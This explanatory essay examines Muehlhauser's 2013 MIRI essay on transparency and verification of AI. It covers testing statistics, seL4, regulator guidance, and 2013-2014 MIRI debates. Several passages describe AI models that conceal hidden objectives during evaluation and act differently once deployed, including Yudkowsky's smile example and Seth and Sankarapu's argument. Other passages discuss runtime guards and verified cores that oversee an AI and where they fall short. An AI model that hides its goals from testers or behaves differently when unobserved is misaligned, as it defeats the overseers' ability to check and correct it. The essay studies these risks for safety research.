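# Muehlhauser's "Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems" and the design of advanced AI

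## What the 2013 essay says

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* is an essay by Luke Muehlhauser on whether people should build AI systems that others can inspect and verify. He published it in August 2013 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he then led. Much of it is quotations from engineers and computer scientists, which Muehlhauser arranged into what he called a common view of the subject. He then listed his doubts about that view.

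Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name in January 2013, after Singularity University bought its annual conference. MIRI (2013) said the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their names. A month later, in *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), the institute announced a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. The essay appeared in the first months of that shift. Muehlhauser was executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He now leads grantmaking on AI governance at the funder Coefficient Giving, according to its page *Luke Muehlhauser*.

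AI research in 2013 had no single dominant method. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked the words in 25 years of paper abstracts and found that neural networks, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and evolutionary algorithms had competed steadily through the 1990s and 2000s. Systems of hand-written rules had already lost ground because a useful system needed too many rules. Then in 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by more than 10 percentage points with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Few people yet knew how influential that result would be. Muehlhauser covered deep learning in two sentences and a footnote, describing it as "another popular machine learning technique" alongside neural networks.

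A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or severe damage. Examples include flight control software and the controller that triggers a car's airbag. Engineers can check such a system by black-box testing, which means feeding it chosen inputs and judging the outputs without looking inside. They can also look inside, and how much they learn depends on the system's transparency, meaning how well people can inspect its workings and understand why it behaves as it does. Access alone does not make a system transparent. Muehlhauser quotes a remark that some technically open systems are so complex that they might as well be black boxes, and he considers the human brain mostly a black box too.

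Formal verification is the most demanding kind of inspection. Someone writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do, and then proves mathematically that the system meets it. Proofs and test results both contribute to assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. Safety engineers gather that evidence in a safety case. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cite a British defence standard that calls for a "reasoned justification based on objective evidence".

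### The common view

The view that Muehlhauser set out comes down to four claims.

1. Black-box testing can give some confidence that a system will behave as intended, but only some.
2. If people can inspect a system's workings, they can use further methods to verify it.
3. The most capable AI methods tend to be among the least transparent.
4. In safety-critical systems, and above all in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could match people across most intellectual tasks, reliability should come before capability.

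Muehlhauser relied most on *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains* (2009), the doctoral thesis of Sebastian Nusser, a computer scientist at Siemens who wanted to use machine learning to control airbags. Nusser reports that safety experts are suspicious of learned models because they often cannot interpret or validate them well enough. High accuracy on the available data does not prove that a model will do well on every possible combination of inputs.

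In an earlier paper, *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann trained a support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary between two classes of data points. It classified the data they had acceptably, but its answer changed arbitrarily in a region where they had no data. Testing on the same data would not have revealed this, but it was visible in a plot of the boundary. That plot had only two dimensions. With many input variables, such behaviour becomes more likely and much harder to find.

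Muehlhauser again quotes Nusser on the tension between capability and transparency. Nusser classes neural networks and support vector machines as strong but hard to read, and decision trees, rule systems and linear models as readable but weaker. A footnote adds a 2003 graph by Schultz and Cronin that plots a handful of methods by flexibility and transparency. Muehlhauser admits that this is a tiny sample but asserts that the trend holds more broadly. The graph and the quotation are weak evidence for a general law, and Nusser was trying to get around the trade-off in the same thesis.

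Nusser's method replaces one large model with several small ones, each restricted to two or three input variables, so that an expert can plot every submodel and check it by eye. He and his colleagues demonstrated it on 250 artificial data points in three dimensions. No submodel was allowed to misclassify a point from one protected class. The first submodel used two of the three variables and missed 53 points of the other class. They trained a second on the points the first had not picked out, and together the two missed only four. When the team protected the other class instead, no pair of variables could separate the data, so they first had to construct a new variable from two of the old ones. The Siemens team used the basic approach in automotive safety electronics. Readable models were therefore usable in real safety work in 2008, at least on problems that people could split into parts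 small enough to plot.

Nusser puts reliability first because a wrong decision in a safety-related system can injure or kill people, and is often irreversible. Muehlhauser himself extended this reasoning to AGI, without giving a separate argument for doing so. Two months later, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he offered autopilot software as an "imperfect analogy" for AI built from the ground up to be safe. Muehlhauser's essay also cites Margaret Boden, who in 1977 likened AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that people would keep control of them.

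### Machine learning, evolution and logic

Muehlhauser could not survey every AI method, so he compared three large families. The largest is machine learning, in which a program learns from data. His chief example is the neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many learned numerical weights. Anyone who has the network can print out the weights, but Zeshan Kurd wrote in 2005 that the network's behaviour is "scattered across its weights and links with little meaning to an observer".

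Kurd had been working on this problem at the University of York. In their earlier paper, Kurd and Kelly observed that industry used neural networks in medicine, process control and defence, but only in advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing argument that they were safe. They wanted such an argument to show, among other things, that a network had learned the right function and would not produce hazardous outputs. Engineers can vary the inputs and watch how the outputs respond, but Kurd and Kelly thought this left the network a black box, and that engineers would have to analyse its neurons and weights to show that it had learned the right function.

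Muehlhauser quotes Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that an auditor could learn far more from a decision tree or a Bayes net than from a neural network. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, and a Bayes net represents uncertain beliefs as a graph of variables linked by probabilities. Muehlhauser agreed only in part, noting that a Bayes net with hundreds of nodes that correspond to no human concept is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network.

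Evolutionary algorithms generate candidate solutions by semi-random mutation and recombination and select the ones that score well. The designer defines success but not how to achieve it, and may end up with a program that works for reasons nobody can find. Melanie Mitchell, in a 1998 textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, described evolved programs as long and complicated, with many irrelevant parts attached to the core that performs the task. He also quotes Fleming and Purshouse, who warned in 2002 against rushing to use these algorithms where safety matters, though they were concerned that a random process can't guarantee good enough results, rather than that the resulting programs are hard to understand.

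In a logic-based system, people write out the knowledge and the rules of inference as logical statements, usually by hand. Each statement has one precise meaning, so a reader can check whether the statements contradict one another or lead to conclusions their author did not intend. Some of these systems also record the assumptions behind each piece of data. Muehlhauser's example comes from a 2000 book by John Fox and Subrata Das. Fox had worked on medical AI since the early 1970s, as he recounts in MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety* (2014). In the book, he and Das urged designers to ask not only "do they work?" about their systems but also "do they work for good reasons?"

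Logic-based systems have a further attraction for Muehlhauser in that some of them lend themselves to formal verification. Chip makers had taken up the technique in earnest after a division bug cost Intel $500 million. For software, he cites work on

- flight control systems
- rail control systems
- pacemakers
- compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions
- operating system kernels
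- multi-agent systems
- outdoor robots and robot swarms.

In some of these cases the researchers verified only part of the program. The list doesn't include nuclear systems, although *Seven More Myths of Formal Methods* (Bowen and Hinchey, 1995), which Muehlhauser quotes a few lines later, names the Sizewell-B nuclear power plant in Britain among the well-known applications of formal methods.

The list is good evidence that engineers can verify software that people wrote for a clear purpose, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Although Muehlhauser placed it in his discussion of logical methods, compilers and pacemakers do not reason about the world from logical statements. Only the agents and robots at the end of the list come close to the systems that worried him.

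He also acknowledged that formal methods have severe limits. Fox had warned in 1993 that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use. Bowen and Hinchey were more concerned with time and money. Even in IBM's CICS, a transaction-processing system often cited as a major success for formal methods, only about a tenth of it was treated formally, though that tenth ran to hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Muehlhauser quotes Bowen and Hinchey as saying that development should be "as formal as possible, but not more formal", but their published article has "as formal as necessary". The difference matters because they were advising engineers to concentrate on the critical parts of a system rather than push proof as far as it would go.

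### The recommendation and the doubts

Muehlhauser saw in the common view an opportunity for differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. He proposed that people who want future AI to be safe and reliable "invest disproportionately in transparent AI methods" and in techniques that make opaque methods more transparent. Investing in transparent methods helps only if those methods become capable enough for people to choose them. Work on making opaque methods more transparent is a hedge in case they don't.

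The essay gives two examples of such work. In 2005, Brian Taylor described ways to extract rules that people can understand from a neural network, so that engineers could formally analyze the rules for safety. Muehlhauser called these methods "still fairly primitive". In 2011, Andrew Ng explained how to find the input that makes a particular node in a network respond most strongly. For a network trained on images, this input is a picture of the visual feature that the node detects. Researchers now call the field that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally interpretability.

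Muehlhauser wrote that the field's consensus was hard to identify, and that he had picked out one common view in order to raise complications. In a note with the same title on the discussion forum LessWrong, he described the view as "not universal by any means" and invited readers to discuss which parts of it were wrong or did not apply well to AGI. The essay ends with three questions that he left open.

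Muehlhauser asked, "How does the transparency of a method change with scale?" He wrote that a logic-based system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayes net with 200 nodes, but he was unsure whether that would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He added that people can at least query the Bayes net for what it "believes" about some X, which they can't necessarily do with the rules. One LessWrong reader objected that the query works only if some node means exactly what the questioner means by X and the questioner knows which node it is. Another replied that a Bayes net can answer many questions that match no single node, such as the probability of A given B.

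He next asked whether his categories "carve reality at its joints" where transparency is concerned, that is, whether knowing that a system is logic-based or a Bayes net reliably predicts how transparent it is. His reason for doubt was that people can in principle use either one to express a probabilistic model of the world. The recommendation depends on the answer, because if the type of method is a poor guide to transparency, a funder cannot pick out the transparent methods by name and would have to examine systems one at a time.

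The last question is how much of a system's transparency is "intrinsic" and how much depends on the quality of the interface through which people inspect it. Muehlhauser wondered how large a "transparency boost" different kinds of system could get from excellent interfaces. In a footnote he cited Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that US forces shot down partly because the Aegis missile system aboard the USS *Vincennes* had an unclear interface. A warship's crew reading a display under pressure is in a different position from researchers who have time to study a model, so the case shows only that a bad interface can be deadly. But if good interfaces could make systems much more transparent, better inspection tools might make neural networks easier to understand without any change to the networks themselves, and there would be less reason to favour logic-based systems from the start.

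## What testing can show and what proof adds

The common view that Muehlhauser describes begins with the claim that black-box testing gives only some confidence in a system. Statistics can be used to calculate how much. If a system fails on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run of n trials, with no failures, is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run is unlikely if p is large, so it is evidence that p is small. By the usual convention, engineers rule out with 95% confidence any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

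A thousand clean trials therefore support a failure rate no higher than about 3 in 1,000. To support 1 in 10,000, a team needs 30,000 clean trials, which may take only a day if the system is a computer program. For critical flight functions, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give an example safety target of less than a one-in-a-billion probability of failure per hour. By the same formula, supporting that target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

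In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use a different rule of thumb: n hours without failure give about even odds of surviving another n. On that rule, even odds of a billion hours of flight without failure require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years. The figure is lower because even odds are a weaker requirement than 95% confidence.

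Both calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. If the engineers who test an airbag controller never drive it over gravel, the bound does not apply to gravel roads. Nusser's support vector machine gave its arbitrary answers in such a gap. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever somebody changes the software.

Airlines do not test for 340,000 years, because engineers have other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that knowledge of a design reduces the amount of testing it needs. Suppose that reviewers have studied a design and are 90% sure that it contains no fault that could make it fail. If it does contain one, it fails at some constant unknown rate, and x is its probability of running for t hours without failure. After t hours without failure, the probability of another t is (0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x). This probability is lowest when x is about 0.49, where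 it is still 97%. For people who know nothing about the design, the same test gives only even odds of another t hours without failure. Most of the reviewers' 90% confidence comes from examining how the system works inside.

### What access to the internals adds

In the LessWrong discussion of the MIRI essay, one reader used quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, to explain why inspection helps. Quicksort picks one item in a list as a pivot, moves smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, and repeats this on each side. Usually the pivots split the list fairly evenly, and the running time grows roughly as n log n for a list of n items. If every pivot is the smallest or largest item left, the time grows as n², which for a million items means tens of thousands of times as much work.

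Someone who tests the program on 1,000 large random lists will almost certainly not see this happen. In a simple version that always uses the first item as its pivot, only about one in 4.6 trillion orderings of 20 items produces the worst case. But an attacker who analyzes the program can build a worst-case list.

Another reader called the example unfair, because black-box tests need not be random and serious testing would soon expose the problem. The objection is partly right, since a list that is already in order triggers the worst case in the simple version, and an experienced tester would try one. But she would try it because she knows how sorting programs work internally. The same reader also conceded that people have "no idea how to properly black-box-test" a system that is abstract, novel and complex, which is a fair description of advanced AI.

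A proof can cover every input at once. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would take about 10²² years to finish. Someone who can read the program can reason about all of them together, just as we can know that a + b equals b + a without trying every pair of numbers.

The seL4 microkernel is a well-known example of formally verified software. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which manages memory, scheduling and communication between programs. In 2009, a team led by Gerwin Klein completed the first machine-checked proof that the code of a general-purpose microkernel meets its specification. Klein told MIRI that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, compared with a few million for Linux. The proof took about 20 person-years.

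Years later the team proved that seL4 also enforces integrity, which roughly means that a program cannot alter data without authority. This proof took a twentieth of the effort of the original. The first proof had shown that the C code implements a much simpler description of the kernel, and integrity carries over from that description to the code, so the team could reason about the description alone. Klein compared this kind of abstraction to the London Underground map, which lets passengers find their way without knowing where the tracks bend.

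Muehlhauser asked Klein one of his open questions, whether a verified program 10,000 times the size of seL4 would be more or less transparent than a Bayes net of similar complexity. Klein did not compare the two. He thought that transparency declines as complexity grows, and that designers can counter this by hiding detail and dividing a system into parts. For instance, they can guarantee that nothing overwrites a device's log by putting a small filter in front of the file system to refuse such requests. They then have to prove only the filter correct, provided that every request passes through it. This approach depends on people choosing the parts, which nobody does when training sets the weights of a neural network. The lesson of seL4 therefore carries over poorly to learned systems, although researchers have proved some narrower properties of trained networks.

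### Doubts about looking inside

One LessWrong reader thought that readable code misleads reviewers. Comments and function names suggest what the code is for, so reviewers skip tests they would otherwise have written. A function may be named for its original task but fail 0.01% of the time at a task added later. The reader proposed having two teams build the same system separately and test each other's compiled programs without the source code. Each team would then test a scrambled copy of its own program, believing it came from the other team.

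The reply was that the objection confuses informal code review with mechanical verification. Comments and names make no difference to a proof checker. The objector answered that people who verify a design can go wrong in the same way, though perhaps less badly. Aviation's record suggests that the problem is manageable. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements. Yet the industry relies mainly on code review, testing and static analysis (automated examination of code without running it), and uses very little formal verification. Bloomfield and Rushby also raise a difficulty that applies to the two-team scheme. Independently developed versions make a system more reliable, but engineers struggle to say by how much, because they cannot assume that the versions fail independently.

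A different reader wondered whether transparency had become a "lost purpose", something people keep pursuing after they have forgotten what it was for. The goal is safety, and transparency may not make a sufficiently complex system possible to verify. This reader suggested building systems in layers with checks in each, and favouring tasks whose results are easy to check. For example, checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. Someone replied that formal verification already works by verifying the parts and then their combination, and that it requires access to the system's structure. Another said they had never seen software that was as easy to verify as to build.

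The suggestion about easy checks is still a good one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a version of it for AI, in which a simple, thoroughly verified "guard" checks the main system's behaviour while it runs. The guard doesn't need access to the main system's internal workings. Nuclear reactor operators similarly judge the state of the core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. In their later position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby complain that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should go the other way. Guards are limited, however, because somebody must be able to say in advance what a dangerous output looks like.

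### The limits of proof

Muehlhauser worried that people would expect too much of formal methods. He gave his reasons in October 2013 in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, which draws most of its examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could invert his encryption system only by factoring a very large number. People called the system "provably secure", but that assumed factoring is hard, which nobody had proved.

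It also depended on a specification of what attackers could do, and real attackers could do more. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an adversary who tricked a user into decrypting a message of the adversary's choice could break the system much more easily. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of another system, RSA, by studying the error messages from failed attacks. Others have extracted secrets from the electrical power a computer draws while it encrypts. Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a four-page security proof for a new kind of digital signature. The proof contained an error, and two years later Hwang and colleagues broke the scheme.

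Software can catch mistakes in a proof by checking each step. Muehlhauser quotes a 2005 remark by Yudkowsky that a very long proof checked this way is as reliable as a short one, so long as the underlying logic is consistent. But no software can check that a specification captures what people care about. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all modern aircraft failures to the requirements or to the analysis behind them. The developers of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor, so a proof that the code met its specification would not have helped. Muehlhauser expected the problem to be worse for AGI, because specifying "friendliness" takes a good deal of philosophy, which he thought people were notoriously bad at.

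Klein also noted, drawing on a paper by Rushby, that even a perfectly verified system can overheat, wear out or be physically destroyed. Proof makes it more probable that the system is correct but does not reduce uncertainty in the world around it. It is therefore most useful where people can state the requirements precisely, and least useful where even the best possible system would be right only half the time.

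The October post still recommends proof as a complement to testing. Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's position on friendly AI as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely won't. He gives no argument for the second claim. Aircraft software is evidence against it as a general rule, though he was writing about systems far more complex than an autopilot.

In *Understanding*, the assurance researcher Bloomfield (2026) accepts that proving software correct would massively increase confidence in it, but says that engineers would still have to ask whether their models were valid, whether they had formulated the right properties and whether their tools were sound. He is more concerned that the people who decide whether to use a system may not understand it, because AI increasingly helps to produce safety documents, and these can be coherent even if no one understands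 the system they describe. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision makers show they can explain, predict and challenge the safety argument. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They also devised tests of a decision maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

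### Systems that can recognise a test

Machine learning removes much of the evidence that lets engineers draw stronger conclusions from tests. As Bloomfield and Rushby observe, engineers cannot yet understand in detail how a large learned model works, so they have to rely on random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods "deliver very low confidence". For such a model, nobody can justify the reviewers' 90% figure in the earlier calculation.

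Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that more hours of testing would not solve the problem. Laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals such an objective whenever it is under evaluation will produce the same test record as a model that never had one. The 3/n bound fails here because its main condition is that tests resemble use, and they differ in whether the model conceals its objective. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from deployment, so the danger is not purely theoretical.

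Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests are often enough for narrower claims, such as that a model has some capability or that its bias stays within a set limit. They also consider the strongest argument for relying on tests more widely, which is that in aviation and medical devices, test results within a well-argued safety case give probabilistic bounds that regulators act on. They answer that people know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions these products will meet, while nothing comparable limits a general-purpose AI model.

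Another difference, which they do not mention, is that aviation's testers can read the code. In MC/DC testing, for instance, testers must show that each condition in a program's decisions can by itself change the outcome, which requires seeing those decisions. The good record of aircraft software is therefore stronger evidence for testing combined with inspection than for judging a system by its outputs alone.

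The case for testing is also stronger because no substitute is ready. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap on its own. They say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by studying behaviour alone.

### What regulators ask of learned components

Certification of aircraft software relies on traceability, which means that developers can link each piece of code to a requirement it serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that a trained model breaks this link because a machine produced its detailed design. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are drafting the standard for aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning. The August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards.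 Aircraft developers could not use it for anything above assurance level C, on a scale where level A, the highest, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

Level C corresponds to "major" failures, which aviation practice tolerates about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without such a failure would support that rate. That is 34 years of running time, which a few dozen copies running in parallel could complete in a year. The drafters may not have reasoned this way, but their ceiling keeps learned models roughly within the range that testing can reach. The two bodies had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

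The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, proposed its own detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. They leave room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, according to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, and the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to carry the framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) described the evidence it has in mind in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators. Developers should

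- declare the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it performs reliably within them
- explain how they selected and labelled their data, and whether the data are representative
- validate the system in abnormal and edge cases as well as normal ones
- watch for declining performance and changes in the data once the system is in service.

Much of this checks whether the tests resemble use. EASA also asks for transparency, but in a less demanding sense than Muehlhauser's. Users and authorities need enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, and the depth of explanation depends on the setting. The agency is widening its guidance, and in June it published a draft that it says covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

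The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page that assurance for machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In principles presented to an advisory committee, the FAA (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. It also calls for gaining experience in low-stakes uses before moving incrementally to more critical ones.

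Nuclear regulators have so far relied more on existing rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that the framework was generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. Nuclear Engineering International describes several gaps in the guides. Some guides assume that a human operator will carry out an action, and the guidance on special computations is not enough to evaluate AI techniques. If a plant used AI in a safety system, the system would need to be "fully tested" before operation. Regulators would have to decide what that means for a model with more possible inputs than anyone can try.

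Bloomfield generalises one of the fundamental principles of British nuclear regulation into a rule that decision makers should understand the risks well enough to accept responsibility for them, and should use the safety case to show that they do. Regulators and industry are also practising on hypothetical cases. In April 2026 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reported on an exercise in which participants worked through the use of AI to monitor a nuclear plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

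## Building AI to be verifiable from the start

Muehlhauser wanted people to invest in transparent methods, which matters most if engineers have to plan for safety from the beginning. In MIRI's interview *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, he described two "cultures" of system safety. People in the first build a working system with ordinary AI methods and try to make it safe near the end. They point out that the systems engineers can formally verify are very limited. People in the second think strong guarantees are generally possible only when engineers design for safety "from the ground up". Most of the machine learning researchers he talked to wanted to add safety late, while people who worked on safety-critical systems wanted to plan for it from the start.

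Vassev, a software researcher at the University of Limerick who had worked with NASA, leaned towards planning for verification from the start. Muehlhauser asked him about a self-driving car, since nobody could yet write "never injure a pedestrian" as a formal requirement. Vassev suggested listing the dangerous situations and specifying what the car must do in each, though a proof would then cover only those situations. For example, the car might slow to 20 mph near a school, or turn off the engine if the brakes fail close to pedestrians.

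Verification also gets harder as systems grow. One common technique, model checking, examines every state a system can reach, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of processes running at once. Ten processes with ten states each have ten billion combined states. Engineers can merge similar states to shrink the model, but Vassev warned that the smaller model may no longer describe the real system adequately.

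Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, told MIRI that engineers could verify code that wasn't designed for verification, but at much greater cost. He had heard this called "post-mortem verification" and agreed that it was undesirable, because engineers who find a serious flaw in a finished system may be unable to do much about it. Engineers who plan for proof tend to choose designs that make it obvious why the system works, and in his experience these were better designs anyway. They can also verify components one at a time if the operating system isolates them from each other. Klein thought better tools might change the economics of verifying code that wasn't designed for it in five to ten years.

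### The argument of October 2013

People from both camps debated this at a meeting about MIRI's strategy on October 27, 2013. MIRI (2014) later published an edited transcript. Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky represented MIRI. Their guests were Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two Stanford researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoc in biophysics who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

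Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is very different from what someone would build with safety in mind. Yudkowsky added that the order of work matters, because engineers who start with a safe architecture know which parts of it can use any method that works. If they start with a large collection of working parts instead, they probably can't add a safe architecture afterward, though they may be able to reuse some of the parts.

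Yudkowsky worried mainly about what he called context change. If engineers run a system 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world, the real-world run does not come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. He trusted statistical guarantees only "to do what the guarantee actually says".

His example was an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy, so it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world in smiley faces instead.

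Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because an AI would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, and it seemed strange that an AI with that understanding would have such a crude goal. Steinhardt also said that conditions change constantly, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understood people perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. Steinhardt's objection is strong against faulty beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions that expose the mistake. It is much weaker against faulty goals, since nothing similar happens when an AI has the wrong goal.

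Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt replied that the Mars rover's designers could rely on a very restricted environment, and that their methods would not carry over well to more complicated ones. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, he thought that statistical approaches could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. He also thought that the more technical research people do on safety, the later they can add it to a system. Building it in from the start takes the least research but requires persuading many more developers to do so.

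Yudkowsky wanted proofs about how the AI reasons, not a logical description of the whole world. He wanted them above all for when the AI rewrites its own code, because errors there can accumulate. For instance, if each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

Amodei questioned how much of the system had to meet this standard. Nobody understood in detail how perceptual modules classified their inputs, but he doubted that this would necessarily make an AI that used one dangerous, since the AI could learn the module's limitations. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He was happy to use a well-understood learning algorithm for vision, provided that it formed beliefs and did not make policy decisions, but he would be much more worried about the same algorithm on "a moon-sized computer".

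When the discussion returned to transparency, Yudkowsky said that if friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because "it's easier to do transparency than I think". Amodei called this the "linchpin point". Yudkowsky thought AI researchers find an algorithm that works, then try to interpret it, and if that is hard, they give up and "use it anyway, of course". Steinhardt thought getting a system to work and understanding it went together, since people need some understanding of a system to debug it. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

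Steinhardt was right about which methods would scale. But Yudkowsky's worry about context has also held up, since some models can now distinguish tests from real use.

### A small verified core

In January 2014 Muehlhauser described a possible design to Steinhardt in a conversation that MIRI (2014) paraphrased. An AI could use "whatever-the-hell-works" for vision and movement, and complicated, unverified planning modules. A relatively small program at the centre would make the decisions, and engineers would verify it rigorously, just as Klein's team had verified seL4 but not the drivers that run on top of it. Muehlhauser could imagine a verified core a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4 within a couple of decades. He was fairly optimistic about program synthesis, in which software generates a program from a specification.

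This design is consistent with Amodei's point about perception and keeps Yudkowsky's demand for rigour about decisions. But the core has to rely on the other modules' reports. If an unverified planner wrongly labels a plan harmless, the core may choose it, even if engineers have proved that the core chooses only plans labelled harmless.

Steinhardt said that researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets formal requirements. He thought it was much harder to find requirements that match what people want, and that few researchers worked on this because they saw no good approach. He also didn't think it was "a slam-dunk" that AI systems needed proofs. Muehlhauser replied that he was making only the normal argument for verifying safety-critical software. He accepted that people would still have to decide what values the AI should have.

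Klein described a more modest arrangement called a simplex architecture, similar to the guard that Bloomfield and Rushby later recommended. His group was investigating it for autonomous vehicles in a US defence research programme. A complex controller normally runs the vehicle, but a simple, high-assurance controller takes over if the vehicle goes outside safe limits. A drone might then fly home or land in a free spot.

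Klein's safety controller only has to recognise trouble and reach a safe state, so it can be much simpler than Muehlhauser's core, which has to make good decisions in general. However, the approach works only if a safe state exists. A drone can reach one by landing, but an AI agent cannot take back an email it has already sent.

Today's language models don't fit Muehlhauser's sketch because they have no separate core. One network uses the same weights to interpret the input and choose the next word or action. Engineers would have to verify the whole network, and Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Klein's arrangement is a better match because engineers can verify the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that controls which files it may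 open.

### MIRI's search for new foundations

Another possibility was to replace the opaque methods altogether, which MIRI began trying to do in 2017. Modern machine learning relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors. Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, wrote that the institute was looking for an alternative that was as broadly applicable but "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go".

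Soares explained the need for a new approach by comparing gradient descent to evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they developed goals of their own, and many now use birth control. Gradient descent might similarly produce a system whose internal goals differ from the one its developers trained it for. He expected an AGI built on principles like those of 2018 to be "too opaque to align in practice". MIRI's new methods did not have to compete with machine learning on speed or ease of use, and Soares did not expect them to handle tasks like image classification soon. MIRI kept the technical details private.

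In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had expressed doubts about a related line of MIRI research. MIRI was seeking a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and make decisions, including how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Dewey had found no case in which such an account had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic about the work. Dewey thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He thought the MIRI research, once mature, had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build safe advanced AI. He still wanted to fund some of it, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.

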